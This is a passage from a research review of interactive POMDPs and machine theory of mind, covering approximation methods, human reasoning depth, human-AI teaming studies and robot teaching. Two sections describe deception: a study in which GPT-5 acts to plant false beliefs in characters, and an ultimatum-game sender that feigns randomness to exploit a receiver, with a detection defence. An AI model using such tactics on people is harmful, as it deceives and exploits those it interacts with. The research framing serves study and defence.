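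The filter is much faster than laying a regular grid over the possible beliefs. On a desktop computer of the time, a level-1 update in the tiger problem took 0.33 seconds with 1,000 particles and 85 seconds with 1,000 grid points, for similar accuracy. At level 2, the filter took almost 12 minutes and the grid took 77. The filter slows down so much because each of the 1,000 particles contains 1,000 more. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles for more deeply nested beliefs, which probably matter less to the final choice.

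In their largest test, an uncrewed aircraft searches a three-by-three grid for a target that may move away if it learns of the danger. The problem has 36 physical states, and each agent has five actions and three observations. A level-1 update with 1,000 particles took about 5 seconds, and a level-2 update with 200 particles took 11 minutes. Planning three steps ahead at level 1 took 21 minutes.

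They also give a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, sampling changes the estimated value of a plan by no more than

ε = D × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2N)

where D is the difference between the highest and the lowest value that the plan can have. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many particles. The resulting guarantee for a whole policy is very cautious. For a three-step tiger game with 1,000 particles, it allows a loss of up to 77.6 points, whereas the worst loss that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz observed was 2.8.

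The bound applies only to level 1. At higher levels, i's estimate of j's belief is also approximate, and a small error in it can change which action i expects j to take. For example, if j has one step left and a belief of 0.89, j will listen, but if the filter estimates that belief as 0.91, i will expect j to open a door.

### Different models, same behaviour

Many models of j differ in ways that don't affect what j does. With one step left in the tiger problem, agents with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.6 will both listen. Two models are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same policy. *Exact Solutions of Interactive POMDPs Using Behavioral Equivalence* (Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) shrinks the problem by keeping one model from each group of equivalent models and giving it the group's total probability.

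With one step left, j's infinitely many possible beliefs fall into three groups, one for each action, with boundaries at 0.1 and 0.9. Agent i therefore needs only three models of j.

Equivalent models must give j the same policy for all the remaining steps, including what j would do after each possible observation. With two steps left, agents with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.6 will still both listen first. But if they then hear a growl from the right, the first will open the left-hand door and the second will listen again, so i has to treat them as different models. For an agent that thinks it is alone, the beliefs now fall into five groups, with boundaries at about 0.02, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.98.

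Merging models loses nothing as long as j affects i only through j's actions. This condition can fail in teaching. If the designer of a tutoring system rewards it for giving the student a true belief, the tutor's reward differs between a student with a belief of 0.3 and one with a belief of 0.6, even if both students act the same way. The tutor would need to keep the two models separate.

Finding the groups also takes computation, because a program has to solve j's planning problem to determine which models are equivalent. The number of groups tends to grow with the horizon, since longer policies can differ in more ways.

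### The tree of possible histories

To plan ahead, i has to consider each action it could take and each observation that could follow. In the two-agent tiger problem it has three actions and six possible observations (a growl from either side, combined with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence). That makes 18 possible beliefs after one step, 324 after two and 104,976 after four.

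The particle filter reduces the computation needed for each belief but not the number of beliefs. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore also sample the observations. At each point in the tree, they keep all of i's actions but follow only the observations that appear in a small number of random draws. In the tiger problem, they drew eight times at each point for horizons of up to five steps and six times for longer ones. Likely observations are drawn repeatedly and unlikely ones often not at all, so the tree has fewer branches.

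The table gives their planning times for the tiger problem at level 1.

| Steps planned | Grid | Particle filter | Particle filter with sampled observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 11 min 22 s | 1 min 44 s | 15 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 19 min 17 s | 2 min 53 s |
| 5 | out of memory | out of memory | 4 min 13 s |

Sampling observations made it possible to plan up to seven steps ahead, which took about 12 minutes. Today's computers are much faster, but with the full tree, each further step multiplies the number of beliefs by 18, so a computer a thousand times faster would allow only two or three more steps.

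Sampling helped less with the aircraft problem, which has only three possible observations, most of which came up in the draws anyway. A three-step plan took 19 minutes instead of 21. A four-step plan took two hours, where previously the computer had run out of memory.

The method also tends to leave out rare observations, which can be the most informative ones. If j is listening, i hears a creak from the right with probability 0.05, so eight draws have a 66% chance of not including one. Agent i can still replan if it hears the creak, but its original plan did not account for that possibility. An assistant talking to a person has the same problem with surprising answers.

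### Predicting the other agent as if the world were visible

Another approach is to use a simpler model of the other agent and solve it more thoroughly. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) does this with I-POMDP Lite, a framework that predicts the other agent's actions as if both agents could see the whole state of the world.

The prediction comes from a nested MDP, which has the following levels:

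- **Level 0:** the agent plans as if the other one acted at random.
- **Level 1:** the agent plans against a level-0 agent.
- **Level 2:** the agent plans against a mixture of level-0 and level-1 agents.

Higher levels are defined in the same way. The designer can choose how much weight each lower level gets in the mixture, and weights them equally if there is no reason to prefer any.

Since both agents see the state, neither has a private belief that the other must model. Each agent therefore needs only one policy per level, a table giving the best action or actions for every state. To plan at level 2, i needs j's tables for levels 0 and 1, and j's level-1 table depends on i's level-0 table. With i's own level-2 table, that makes four. A level-5 plan needs only ten, because the program can compute each table once and reuse it.

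The amount of computation therefore grows only linearly with the nesting level. With k levels, h steps and |S| states, it is on the order of k × h × |S|². The saving depends on having a single model per level. If i is also unsure what j wants, it needs separate tables for each goal that j might have.

In I-POMDP Lite, the planning agent still can't see the state, so it keeps an ordinary belief over physical states and uses the nested MDP to look up the other agent's likely action in each one. This makes the problem close to a single-agent POMDP, for which there are good approximate methods. In Hoang and Low's equations, the planner's next belief also depends on the other agent's action, so the planner treats that action as visible. This assumption would not fit the tiger problem, where an agent has to infer the other's action from creaking doors.

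Hoang and Low tested I-POMDP Lite in zero-sum games with 10 states and, for each player, three actions and eight observations. They used one opponent that saw the state only through observations, as the interactive POMDP assumed, and another that saw everything, as I-POMDP Lite assumed. They compared I-POMDP Lite with an interactive POMDP solved by a method that tracks only the beliefs the opponent could reach from a given list of starting beliefs. Even with this restriction, the number of interactive states rose from 66,110 for two steps to 1,587,010 for three, and the program ran out of memory.

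| Planner | Steps planned | Planning time | Score against the opponent with partial sight | Score against the opponent with full sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP | 2 | 177 s | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 0.02 s | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 24 s | 17.4 | 24.7 |

I-POMDP Lite did at least as well as the interactive POMDP, even against the opponent that fitted the interactive POMDP's assumption. Hoang and Low attribute this largely to I-POMDP Lite's ability to plan further ahead. That can't be the whole explanation, because I-POMDP Lite scored about as well planning one step ahead as the interactive POMDP did planning two. The comparison used only one approximate method for solving the interactive POMDP, and an exact solution might do better.

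The interactive POMDP lost heavily to the opponent that could see everything because it underestimated what that opponent knew. Overestimating the other side is the safer error in a contest, but it may be the worse one when helping a person, because an assistant that assumes the person already knows everything has no reason to tell them anything.

Hoang and Low also tried the nested MDP alone in a traffic game with more than 18,000 states, where an automated car has to cross a junction without hitting a human-driven car. Planning at levels 1 and 2 led to lower penalties for delays and accidents than treating the other car as noise. However, the "human" driver was a script that chose its actions as if the automated car acted at random, which is close to how the nested MDP models a level-0 agent.

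The loss from a wrong prediction provably grows at most in proportion to the error in the predicted probabilities, but the constant in this bound is very large. With three actions, eight observations and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is useful only if every predicted probability is within about a tenth of a percentage point of its true value.

The assumption of a visible world has a more basic drawback for teaching. The nested MDP describes someone who sees everything and believes the other agent does too. In the word game, such a person would think the assistant already knew the target word, so they would have nothing to teach it. A model of teaching that takes little compute still needs one agent who lacks information and another who knows that the first lacks it, as in the assistance games discussed later.

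### Learning the planner

The methods described so far need the transition, observation and reward functions as inputs. *IPOMDP-Net* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2019) instead learns them, using a neural network with the structure of an interactive POMDP that both updates nested beliefs and chooses actions. The unknown functions are weights in the network and start out random. Because the whole network is differentiable, training can adjust all these weights together, using the rewards the agent receives.

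After training, the network plans in new versions of the environment without further rewards. Han and Gmytrasiewicz report that it did better than a network without a built-in model and generalized better to larger environments.

To choose actions, the network uses an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that the agent will know the state for certain after its next action. Planning then takes much less computation, but QMDP gives no value to gathering information. Suppose the tiger problem had an extra action, waiting, that carried no penalty. An agent using QMDP would never accept the one-point penalty for listening, because it would expect to find out where the tiger was anyway. If it started out unsure, it would wait forever. A learner that has to decide which questions are worth asking needs a planner that accounts for the value of information.

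### Someone has to supply the models

Even a perfect algorithm would need a list of models that the other agent might have, a starting probability for each, and a description of what that agent does at level 0. When the other agent is a person, these are guesses about psychology.

Ng, Boakye and colleagues point out in *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* that the transition and observation probabilities are rarely known exactly in real applications. Their agent learns them by counting. If it believes an action has led from one state to another in 6 out of 8 cases, it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.75. It can't see the states directly, so it is also unsure of the counts and has to include them in the hidden state, together with counts of what the other agent has observed.

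Including the counts makes the problem far larger. Leaving out the agents' models of each other, a problem with two physical states and six possible observations has up to 4 states for two similar agents before the counts are included, by the paper's formula. After ten observations, it has up to about 36 million. In preliminary results on the tiger problem, the learning agent earned more than one that started from the same estimates and never revised them. But the designer still has to list the possible states, actions and observations, and the agent doesn't learn what the other agent wants.

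The starting probabilities can matter throughout an interaction. Suppose an assistant assigns a 99% probability to a person answering literally and 1% to the person steering the search, and each answer is twice as likely if they are steering. Steering becomes the more likely explanation only after seven such answers, whereas one would have been enough if the assistant had started at 50%.

The choice of level-0 behaviour has even larger effects. A level-0 person in the word game would treat the assistant's questions as noise, and so would think their answers didn't affect what the assistant did. If there is also no penalty for lying, yes and no are equally good, and the model predicts that the person will answer at random. A level-1 assistant that expects random answers will ignore them. A level-2 person who expects to be ignored also has no reason to prefer either answer, and the same argument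 applies at every higher level.

Adding levels will never produce communication from this starting point. The designer has to assume that someone at the lowest level answers questions truthfully or takes answers at face value. This assumption is sensible for people, but it comes from knowledge of how they use language, not from the mathematics of planning.

Recent work still relies on such choices. For example, Callaghan and colleagues had to decide in advance which habits the teachers in their card-sorting study might have.

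### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Large language models have read a great deal about what people want and do, so they may be able to suggest candidate models that a designer would otherwise write by hand. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combine one with inverse planning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the goals and beliefs behind them. Their method has four steps:

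1. The language model lists hypotheses about what the person wants and can also give each one a starting probability.
2. At each moment, it considers what the person can see and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis.
3. The system observes what the person does.
4. An ordinary program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the new probabilities.

In one test, someone walks through a series of rooms with three restaurants. They pass the Chinese restaurant, go far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and return to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48.4%. The same language model, GPT-4o, gave it 1.2% when asked directly. In a version where the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the combined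 method gave the hypothesis only 0.3%.

Gelpí and colleagues then tried ten different routes and seven language models. The combined method's answers correlated with those of an exact Bayesian calculation for all seven models, and the correlation was 0.94 for GPT-4o. Smaller models generally did worse when they had to apply Bayes' rule themselves, so much of the gain came from leaving the arithmetic to a program. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

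The method performs worse when people have false beliefs. Gelpí and colleagues also tested the combined method on a benchmark in which someone searches an apartment for an object and the system has to infer what they are looking for. It answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. When the person searching had a false belief about where things were, it scored only 46.6%, close to GPT-4's 42.7% and far below people's 76.7%.

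A language model also doesn't remove the problem of starting assumptions. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the calculations can take a lot of computing power and that the language model may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses. If it leaves out the true one, the result may look precise and still be wrong. The people in these tests also had no reason to think about the observer. To model someone who is steering an assistant, the language model would have to estimate how that person expects the assistant to react.

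### Predicting behaviour with programs

Predicting behaviour may not always require modelling beliefs and goals. Much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for a green light before crossing a road. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour. The method, ROTE, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which programs are most likely and combines their predictions.

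Each program names one action at every step. To allow for mistakes, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, for example, the named action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02. A single wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that predicted correctly. ROTE can also drop programs that have become very unlikely and add new ones in their place.

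Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where an agent moves around walls and carries coloured blocks. Ten people acted out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid, and ROTE predicted their next moves better than the other automatic methods tested, including one that uses a language model to help infer beliefs and goals. Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to make the same kind of prediction, and report that ROTE reached human-level accuracy overall. But people were much better at predicting some routines, including clockwise patrols and moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

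Writing the programs takes time, so ROTE is slower than some other methods for a single prediction. Once ROTE has written a program, it can run the program for many steps with almost no computation, whereas methods that query a language model have to query it again at every step. ROTE could also apply its programs to a new grid layout without rewriting them, although its predictions became less accurate.

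The results show that one can predict routine behaviour well without nested beliefs, but the test favoured this approach because the participants were acting out routines that the researchers had written as programs. In a second test, set in a simulated household with 19 possible actions, ROTE also did better than the other methods, though it was predicting only which tool agents run by language models would use next.

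In interactive POMDP terms, these programs are subintentional models. Their predictions can depend on what an assistant does, but they don't explain why the person reacts that way. Suppose a person has learned to answer "yes" to "hammer" because the assistant then asks about other wooden things. A program could capture this habit from a few examples. If a software update changed how the assistant chose its questions, the program would keep predicting the old answer until new behaviour contradicted it. A model that included the person's beliefs about the assistant could predict that the person would answer differently once they noticed the change.

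## How deep does reasoning about each other's beliefs need to go with people?

Each extra level of nested beliefs gives a planner more models to solve, so it helps to know how many levels people use. In experiments, people mostly reason one or two levels deep, though their choices in some simple competitive games fit three levels. AI systems that plan one level above a person have worked better with people in small games, but there is little evidence that going deeper helps. An agent that stops at any level can also be manipulated by someone who reasons more deeply.

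### How many levels people use

Researchers have measured this with games in which two players take turns to either stay or move on. If a player stays, the game ends and both get the payoffs for the current position. For example, the two players might share ten points as follows:

| Position | Who chooses | First player's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First player | 6 | 4 |
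| B | Opponent | 5 | 5 |
| C | First player | 2 | 8 |
| D | Nobody (the game ends) | 8 | 2 |

At B, a myopic opponent (level 0) compares only the 5 points for staying with the 8 points at C, so it moves to C. The first player can then move to D and take 8 points. A predictive opponent (level 1) realizes that the first player would leave C for D, so it stays at B.

A first player who expects a myopic opponent should therefore move on from A, because 8 points are better than 6. A first player who expects a predictive opponent should stay, because moving on would earn only 5 points. Moving on fits level-1 reasoning, and staying fits level-2 reasoning. Over many games with different payoffs, a player's choices show which level best describes that player.

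In two large experiments, how deeply people reasoned about each other's beliefs depended on the kind of game. When the players' payoffs didn't add up to a fixed total, people reasoned at level 1 or 2, and level 1 was more common. Games with a fixed total, like the one in the example, are simpler and more competitive. In those games, most people expected a level-1 opponent and so reasoned at level 2. *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* (Doshi, Qu and colleagues, 2012) modelled data of this kind with a simplified interactive POMDP plus standard models of how people learn and choose.

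*Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) extended this approach to longer games with a fixed total payoff, and people's behaviour was consistent with level 3. Participants believed they were playing against a person, but their opponent was a program designed to be myopic, predictive or "super-predictive" (level 2).

The extended model differs from an ideal reasoner in two ways. It uses the softmax choice rule, because participants made many mistakes, and it weakens the evidence, because they learned slowly about their opponent:

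b′(m) ∝ b(m) × Pr(o | m)^γ

Here, m is a model of the opponent and o is what the participant has just seen the opponent do. An ideal reasoner has γ = 1. The fitted values ranged from 0.05 to 0.22, so participants needed about 5 to 20 observations to change their minds as much as an ideal reasoner would after one. If people learn about AI systems at a similar rate, one or two examples probably won't be enough for users to learn that an assistant has changed how it behaves.

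Qu and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one, in which people only keep track of how often the opponent has moved on or stayed. For participants with a super-predictive opponent, the mean squared error in predicting how well they chose was 0.0009 with the interactive POMDP, 0.0082 with the simpler model, and 0.45 with random choice. For participants with a myopic opponent, the simpler model did worse than random choice.

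So people seem to do more than count their opponent's past moves. But even if a model fits their choices well, that can't show whether they work through the nested beliefs or use a shortcut that leads to the same choices.

The deepest reasoning also appeared in games where the players' interests were directly opposed, which is very unlike the usual situation of a person with an assistant. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) reviews earlier research and concludes that people tend to reason one level deep and go deeper when they notice an opponent doing so. Even in competitive games, reasoning beyond two levels brings diminishing returns.

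### Training a robot level by level

If a person adapts to a robot at level 1, the robot needs level 2 to anticipate how they will adapt. *NestRL* approximates this by training agents one level at a time instead of solving the interactive POMDP:

1. **Level 0:** The designers write several robot policies by hand. Each follows its own plan and has no model of its partner.
2. **Level 1:** Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward, trains a set of simulated people. Each one practises with several of the fixed robots. It doesn't know in advance which one it will meet, so it learns to watch the robot and adapt.
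3. **Level 2:** The designers freeze the simulated people and train the final robot with them. The robot doesn't know which simulated person it has as a partner, so it has to work this out while its partner is adapting to it.

The final robot doesn't keep an explicit belief about its partner's beliefs. A neural network summarizes what has happened so far, and the robot uses that summary and its current observations to choose its actions.

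Freezing each level is meant to stop the two sides from developing private signals. Two agents that learn together can come to rely on arbitrary habits that no outsider would understand. Agents trained together succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners, but in only 18.75% with partners from other training runs. With nested training, the success rate fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

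*NestRL* also proves that private signals cannot emerge, provided that the handwritten policies contain none and that some single policy would work perfectly with every training partner. The designer's choice of level 0 therefore matters as much here as it does when solving an interactive POMDP directly.

The main test was a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which neither player can finish a dish alone. The players can make one of three salads, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen. They can't talk, so they have to settle on a salad by watching each other. The robot's partners were simulated people it had not trained with.

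The table shows how often the team succeeded with NestRL's own design and with five others, which differ mainly in how they infer what a partner is doing. They were originally trained only with partners that didn't adapt.

| Agent design | Success with original training | Success with nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
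| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Nested training helped every design, and three of the other designs did at least as well with it as NestRL's own. So the gain comes mostly from practising with partners who adapt, rather than from NestRL's way of representing them. With their original training, the other designs succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that didn't adapt, so a high score with fixed partners is weak evidence of how well an agent will do with people.

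The levels also produced different behaviour. The simulated people learned to wait. When paired with a fixed robot, they chose a salad after it did in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 robot learned that its partners wait, so it chose first in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. Agents with the original training chose first less than half the time, which often led to deadlock.

In a harder version, each partner could make only some of the salads, and the robot learned to pick up one ingredient and see how its partner reacted. NestRL succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 28% to 41% for the other designs. But the other designs had only their original training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

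All these partners were simulated, and the new ones came from the same training procedure as the old ones. An earlier paper on the method, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), also used only simulated partners. In that paper, the method had a success rate of 90% with eight new partners, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method.

*NestRL* adds a study with 25 people, each of whom played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE. They completed the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The average difference between the agents was about half its standard deviation across people (d_z = 0.48). NestRL's success rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive.

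This is good evidence that training with simulated people can carry over to real ones. It is weaker evidence for nested training in particular, because PACE was trained with its original method and the two agents also differ in design. The study is small, and the game has a shared goal that both players know. The method has not been tested with people who have private information or whose goals differ from the robot's.

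### Planning with what the person believes about the AI

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person and an AI agent have to put out a fire. They need both a hydrant and an extinguisher, and each can fetch one. The hydrant is closer to both. If the AI expects the person to go for the hydrant no matter what, it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it knows the person is watching where it goes, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which may be faster overall.

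Yu and colleagues tested this idea in a grid world where each player could reach two goals, such as a star and a triangle. The team scored only if both players reached the same shape without colliding. The players could see each other move but couldn't communicate.

First, 190 people played with an assigned goal, and a neural network was trained to predict their moves. It correctly predicted 79% of moves in new data, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people always take the shortest path. This network served as the level-0 model. The level-1 model describes a person who assumes that the AI moves as the network predicts and uses Bayes' rule to infer the AI's goal.

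In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to one of five AI agents and had them play 30 games each. One agent had trained with the level-1 model, so it planned with the person's beliefs about its goal. The comparison agents were:

- an agent that had trained with the level-0 model, and so expected people to ignore what it did;
- an agent that had trained with a copy of itself;
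- two agents that had trained with varied groups of artificial partners.

The agent that planned with people's beliefs did best, and significantly better than the one that expected people to ignore it (p < 0.0001). The p-value doesn't measure how large the benefit was, but simulations give some idea. With a simulated level-1 person, the belief-aware agent scored 0.77 and the level-0 agent scored 0.66.

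However, with a simulated person who ignored the AI, the belief-aware agent scored 0.58 and the level-0 agent scored 0.63. Deeper reasoning is only better if it matches the person, and an AI system that assumes people are watching it when they aren't loses some of the benefit of modelling them.

People weren't very good at inferring the AI's intentions either. In a separate experiment with 300 people, those watching ordinary agents identified the right goal only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People did better when Yu and colleagues trained the agent to make its goal obvious, and best when that training used the level-1 model. So an AI system that relies on people to infer its plans may need to make those plans easier to see.

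In their card-sorting game, Callaghan and colleagues tested a learner that also took account of what the person thought it knew. They compared it with two other learners. One made two statements instead of one whenever the teacher model would have called for two, and the other did so at random.

This design separates the timing of the feedback from its content. After single statements, which were of the same kind for all three learners, people chose more informative cards for the two learners whose timing came from the teacher model than for the one with random timing, so timing helped on its own. Content also helped. After two statements, the learner that modelled its teacher had an advantage over each of the others with a d_z of about 0.6, somewhat larger than the effect in the study with NestRL.

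People rated the usefulness of this learner's feedback at 3.62 on average, compared with 3.14 for each of the others. They may also have needed fewer cards than with the learner that shared its timing, but the overall test across the three learners was not statistically significant. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people tend to teach such a learner better, though they may not notice that they do.

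An AI system can plan with a person's beliefs only if it can find out what they are. Brooks and Szafir tested whether people reveal their beliefs by how they move. A person walking past a robot arm, for example, will keep further away if they think it might suddenly swing out.

In an online experiment, 102 people moved a character across a grid past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the person, and participants knew which of these it would do. An inference method based on a simplified interactive POMDP was then used to estimate, from their moves alone, what they expected the robot to do. The moves did contain information about these expectations, but the estimates were noisy. The method also assumed that people didn't change their minds about the robot, which NestRL's partners do all the time.

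### Language models in live conversations

The studies above used small games and agents built for them. A language model can talk about almost anything, and researchers have developed ways to improve its theory of mind. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions* tests whether four of these methods also help in conversation:

- a prompt that has the model predict what might happen next and reflect on it;
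- a prompt that has it take the other person's perspective;
- fine-tuning on theory-of-mind examples;
- reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions.

The methods improved the scores of two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, on standard theory-of-mind tests, though reinforcement learning was possible only for Llama. The researchers then compared the improved versions with the originals in simulated conversations.

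When the user wanted help with a specific task, such as a maths problem, a document or a piece of code, no method gave a reliable improvement. On one set of questions, the best method raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.25 points, from 83.2%. All four methods slightly lowered Llama's overall accuracy.

The results were better for emotional support. In one set of mental health conversations, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58. For Llama, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved some aspects of the conversation but lowered its ratings for ethics.

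Finally, 100 people discussed a problem such as academic pressure or a crisis at work, and ranked the versions' replies over three rounds. They had no significant preference. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between people's rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama.

This shows that a better score on questions about characters in a story is a poor guide to whether a model will help someone more. Theory of mind may still be useful in conversation, since the gains may have been too small to notice, different people wanted different things, and both models date from 2024.

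Researchers have also tested whether language models can change what others believe by acting instead of talking. For example, a model could send one character out of the room and then move some keys from the table to a drawer, so that the character who stayed believes they are in the drawer while the other still thinks they are on the table. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time across 600 tasks like this. It was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although people performed more consistently across contexts. Both people and models found it easier to bring about true beliefs than false ones.

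These tasks require the kind of planning that an interactive POMDP describes, because an action's value depends on what someone else will conclude from it. The same ability could help a tutor show a student something or help a deceiver hide it. Language models have advanced considerably since GPT-5, so current models can probably score higher than it did.

### When the other side reasons more deeply

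Since an agent only considers models below its own level, it will mistake a deeper reasoner for a shallower one. Alon and colleagues show how a deceiver can exploit this in their repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. The receiver considers three kinds of sender:

- one that makes random offers;
- one that starts low and raises its offers after rejections, but wants to keep at least 0.1;
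- one that does the same but wants to keep at least 0.5.

With either of the last two, the receiver should reject low offers to get higher ones later. With a random sender, rejecting an offer has no effect on the next one, so the receiver should accept every offer.

A sender that can model the receiver will therefore pretend to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two bargaining senders would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver concludes that the offers are random, the sender cuts them sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. The sender ends up with 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects it to get.

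The low offers don't give the sender away, because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with the same probability. Any sequence of 12 offers is therefore as likely as any other, including one generous offer followed by 11 low ones.

A sequence of offers can be the best match for a model and still be very strange. A random sender would make 11 offers in a row of 0.2 or less in fewer than one in a million games. The receiver can notice that something is wrong without understanding the sender's plan.

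### Noticing that the model has failed

Alon and colleagues use this idea in a defence they call the ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph. When even the best available explanation doesn't fit, the agent switches to a fixed policy.

Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* gives two such policies. In a zero-sum game, the agent switches to a minimax strategy, which minimizes its worst possible loss. In a game where both sides can gain, such as the ultimatum game, it uses a "grim trigger", responding to exploitation by refusing to cooperate from then on.

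Refusing money works as a threat, even though it looks irrational in any single round. A sender that models the receiver well can foresee that a long run of low offers will end the arrangement, so it has a reason to offer more. The check reduced exploitation in both games.

A deceiver who knows how the defence works can take as much as possible without triggering it. Alon and colleagues accept this, but point out that the deceiver can still get away with less than before. The threat also deters only senders who anticipate it. If a sender doesn't, the receiver will carry it out and both will lose money.

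With people, the most serious problem is that unexpected behaviour isn't always hostile. In the word game, someone might say yes to "hammer" to steer the assistant towards "violin". A shallow model can't explain that answer either, but the person is trying to help. A check that only measures surprise can't distinguish this person from a deceiver, and a grim trigger would punish both. An assistant that shares the person's goal would do better to ask what they meant.

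Reasoning more deeply does not always help. Alon reports that agents at higher levels are better at detecting a bluff but can also see intentions in random or harmless behaviour. In one of his models, a buyer pretends to want one item to get the seller to lower the price of another. A seller who anticipates this learns to ignore what buyers seem to prefer, and so gets no information from honest buyers either.

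## Which restrictions turn teaching into a smaller problem?

A person who teaches a robot knows what it should learn but can't see what it has learned so far. Researchers have mostly built models smaller than a full interactive POMDP for this problem, though it seems to require one. These models make assumptions about who knows what, who sees which actions and who moves when, and each assumption simplifies a particular part of the calculation.

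### A robot with a full model of its teacher

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed that a robot should treat learning from a person as an interactive POMDP. The robot's hidden state would contain:

- the physical state of the world;
- the details of the task, such as the angle at which to hold a screwdriver;
- a model of the teacher, including what the teacher believes about the world, the task and the robot's own beliefs.

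The robot treats everything the teacher does, including words, gestures and glances, as an observation. Anything the robot does, whether moving a cup or raising its eyebrows, counts as an action, and it always picks the action with the highest expected reward. One option is to reward the robot for being certain about the task, which makes it try to learn quickly.

Woodward and Wood expected several kinds of useful exchange to follow from planning, without a programmer having to write rules for them:

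- **Interruption:** the teacher is explaining one thing, and the robot says that it already understands this but is unsure about something else.
- **Clarification:** the robot asks whether the teacher really meant what it thought it saw or heard.
- **Correction:** the robot thinks that the teacher has misunderstood its question, and explains what it was really asking.

The robot would also keep quiet when speaking might interrupt a teacher who was telling it something useful. If it pointed at an object, it would stop once it was fairly sure the teacher had noticed.

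They admitted that the computation grows exponentially with the nesting depth, the number of steps planned and the complexity of the state. They hoped sampling would help but still expected computation to be a major problem. They also left open how deep the nesting should go and what model should be at the bottom.

### A robot with a simple model of its teacher

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, tested an ordinary POMDP. People taught a virtual robot to put one of three balls at one of four distances from one of the other two, which makes 24 possible tasks. The robot could pick up a ball, slide it around, or light it up as if to ask "this one?". The teacher could only press the space bar to show approval.

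A press doesn't show what the teacher is approving of, so the robot's hidden state included both the task and the reason for a press. The teacher might be approving the choice of which ball to move, which ball to put it near, or the distance, or might have pressed by mistake. A fifth value meant that the teacher was still waiting.

The researchers chose the probabilities by intuition. When the robot lit the right ball, the chance of a press in each half-second rose from zero to 10% over two seconds. The chance of an accidental press was 0.5% per half-second, or about one press every 100 seconds. The robot looked 2.5 seconds ahead, chose actions that would reduce its uncertainty, and stopped when it was more than 98% sure of the task.

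The simulated teacher is a subintentional model. It reacts to what the robot does but has no beliefs about what the robot has understood.

In the experiment, 22 people each taught both this robot and one that another participant secretly controlled, in random order. Both robots identified the right task every time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the teachers rated the POMDP robot's intelligence at 8.26 on average and the human-controlled robot's at 9.30. Woodward and Wood report that this difference was not significant, but all but one of the teachers rated the human-controlled robot at least as highly.

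The POMDP robot also took longer. It always checked other distances and waited for a second press in case the first had been an accident. The human-controlled robot often stopped after one press.

This caution was useful when people made mistakes. In one trial, the teacher accidentally pressed the space bar after three seconds, while the wrong ball was lit. The robot picked up that ball and tried moving it around. As no more presses came, it gradually concluded that the first had been a mistake, and after 36 seconds it put the ball down.

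But silence can have other causes. A teacher who thought one press was enough might wait for the robot to continue, and the robot would take this silence as evidence of a mistake too. To consider this explanation, it would need a model of what the teacher thinks the robot knows. The experiment shows that a fixed model can be good enough for a small task with a cooperative teacher, but it did not compare the fixed model with an interactive POMDP.

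Woodward and Wood planned to move to an interactive POMDP next, because a robot that knew why someone wanted a task done could serve that person better. They noted that this would make an already hard problem harder.

### From the full update to Bayes' rule

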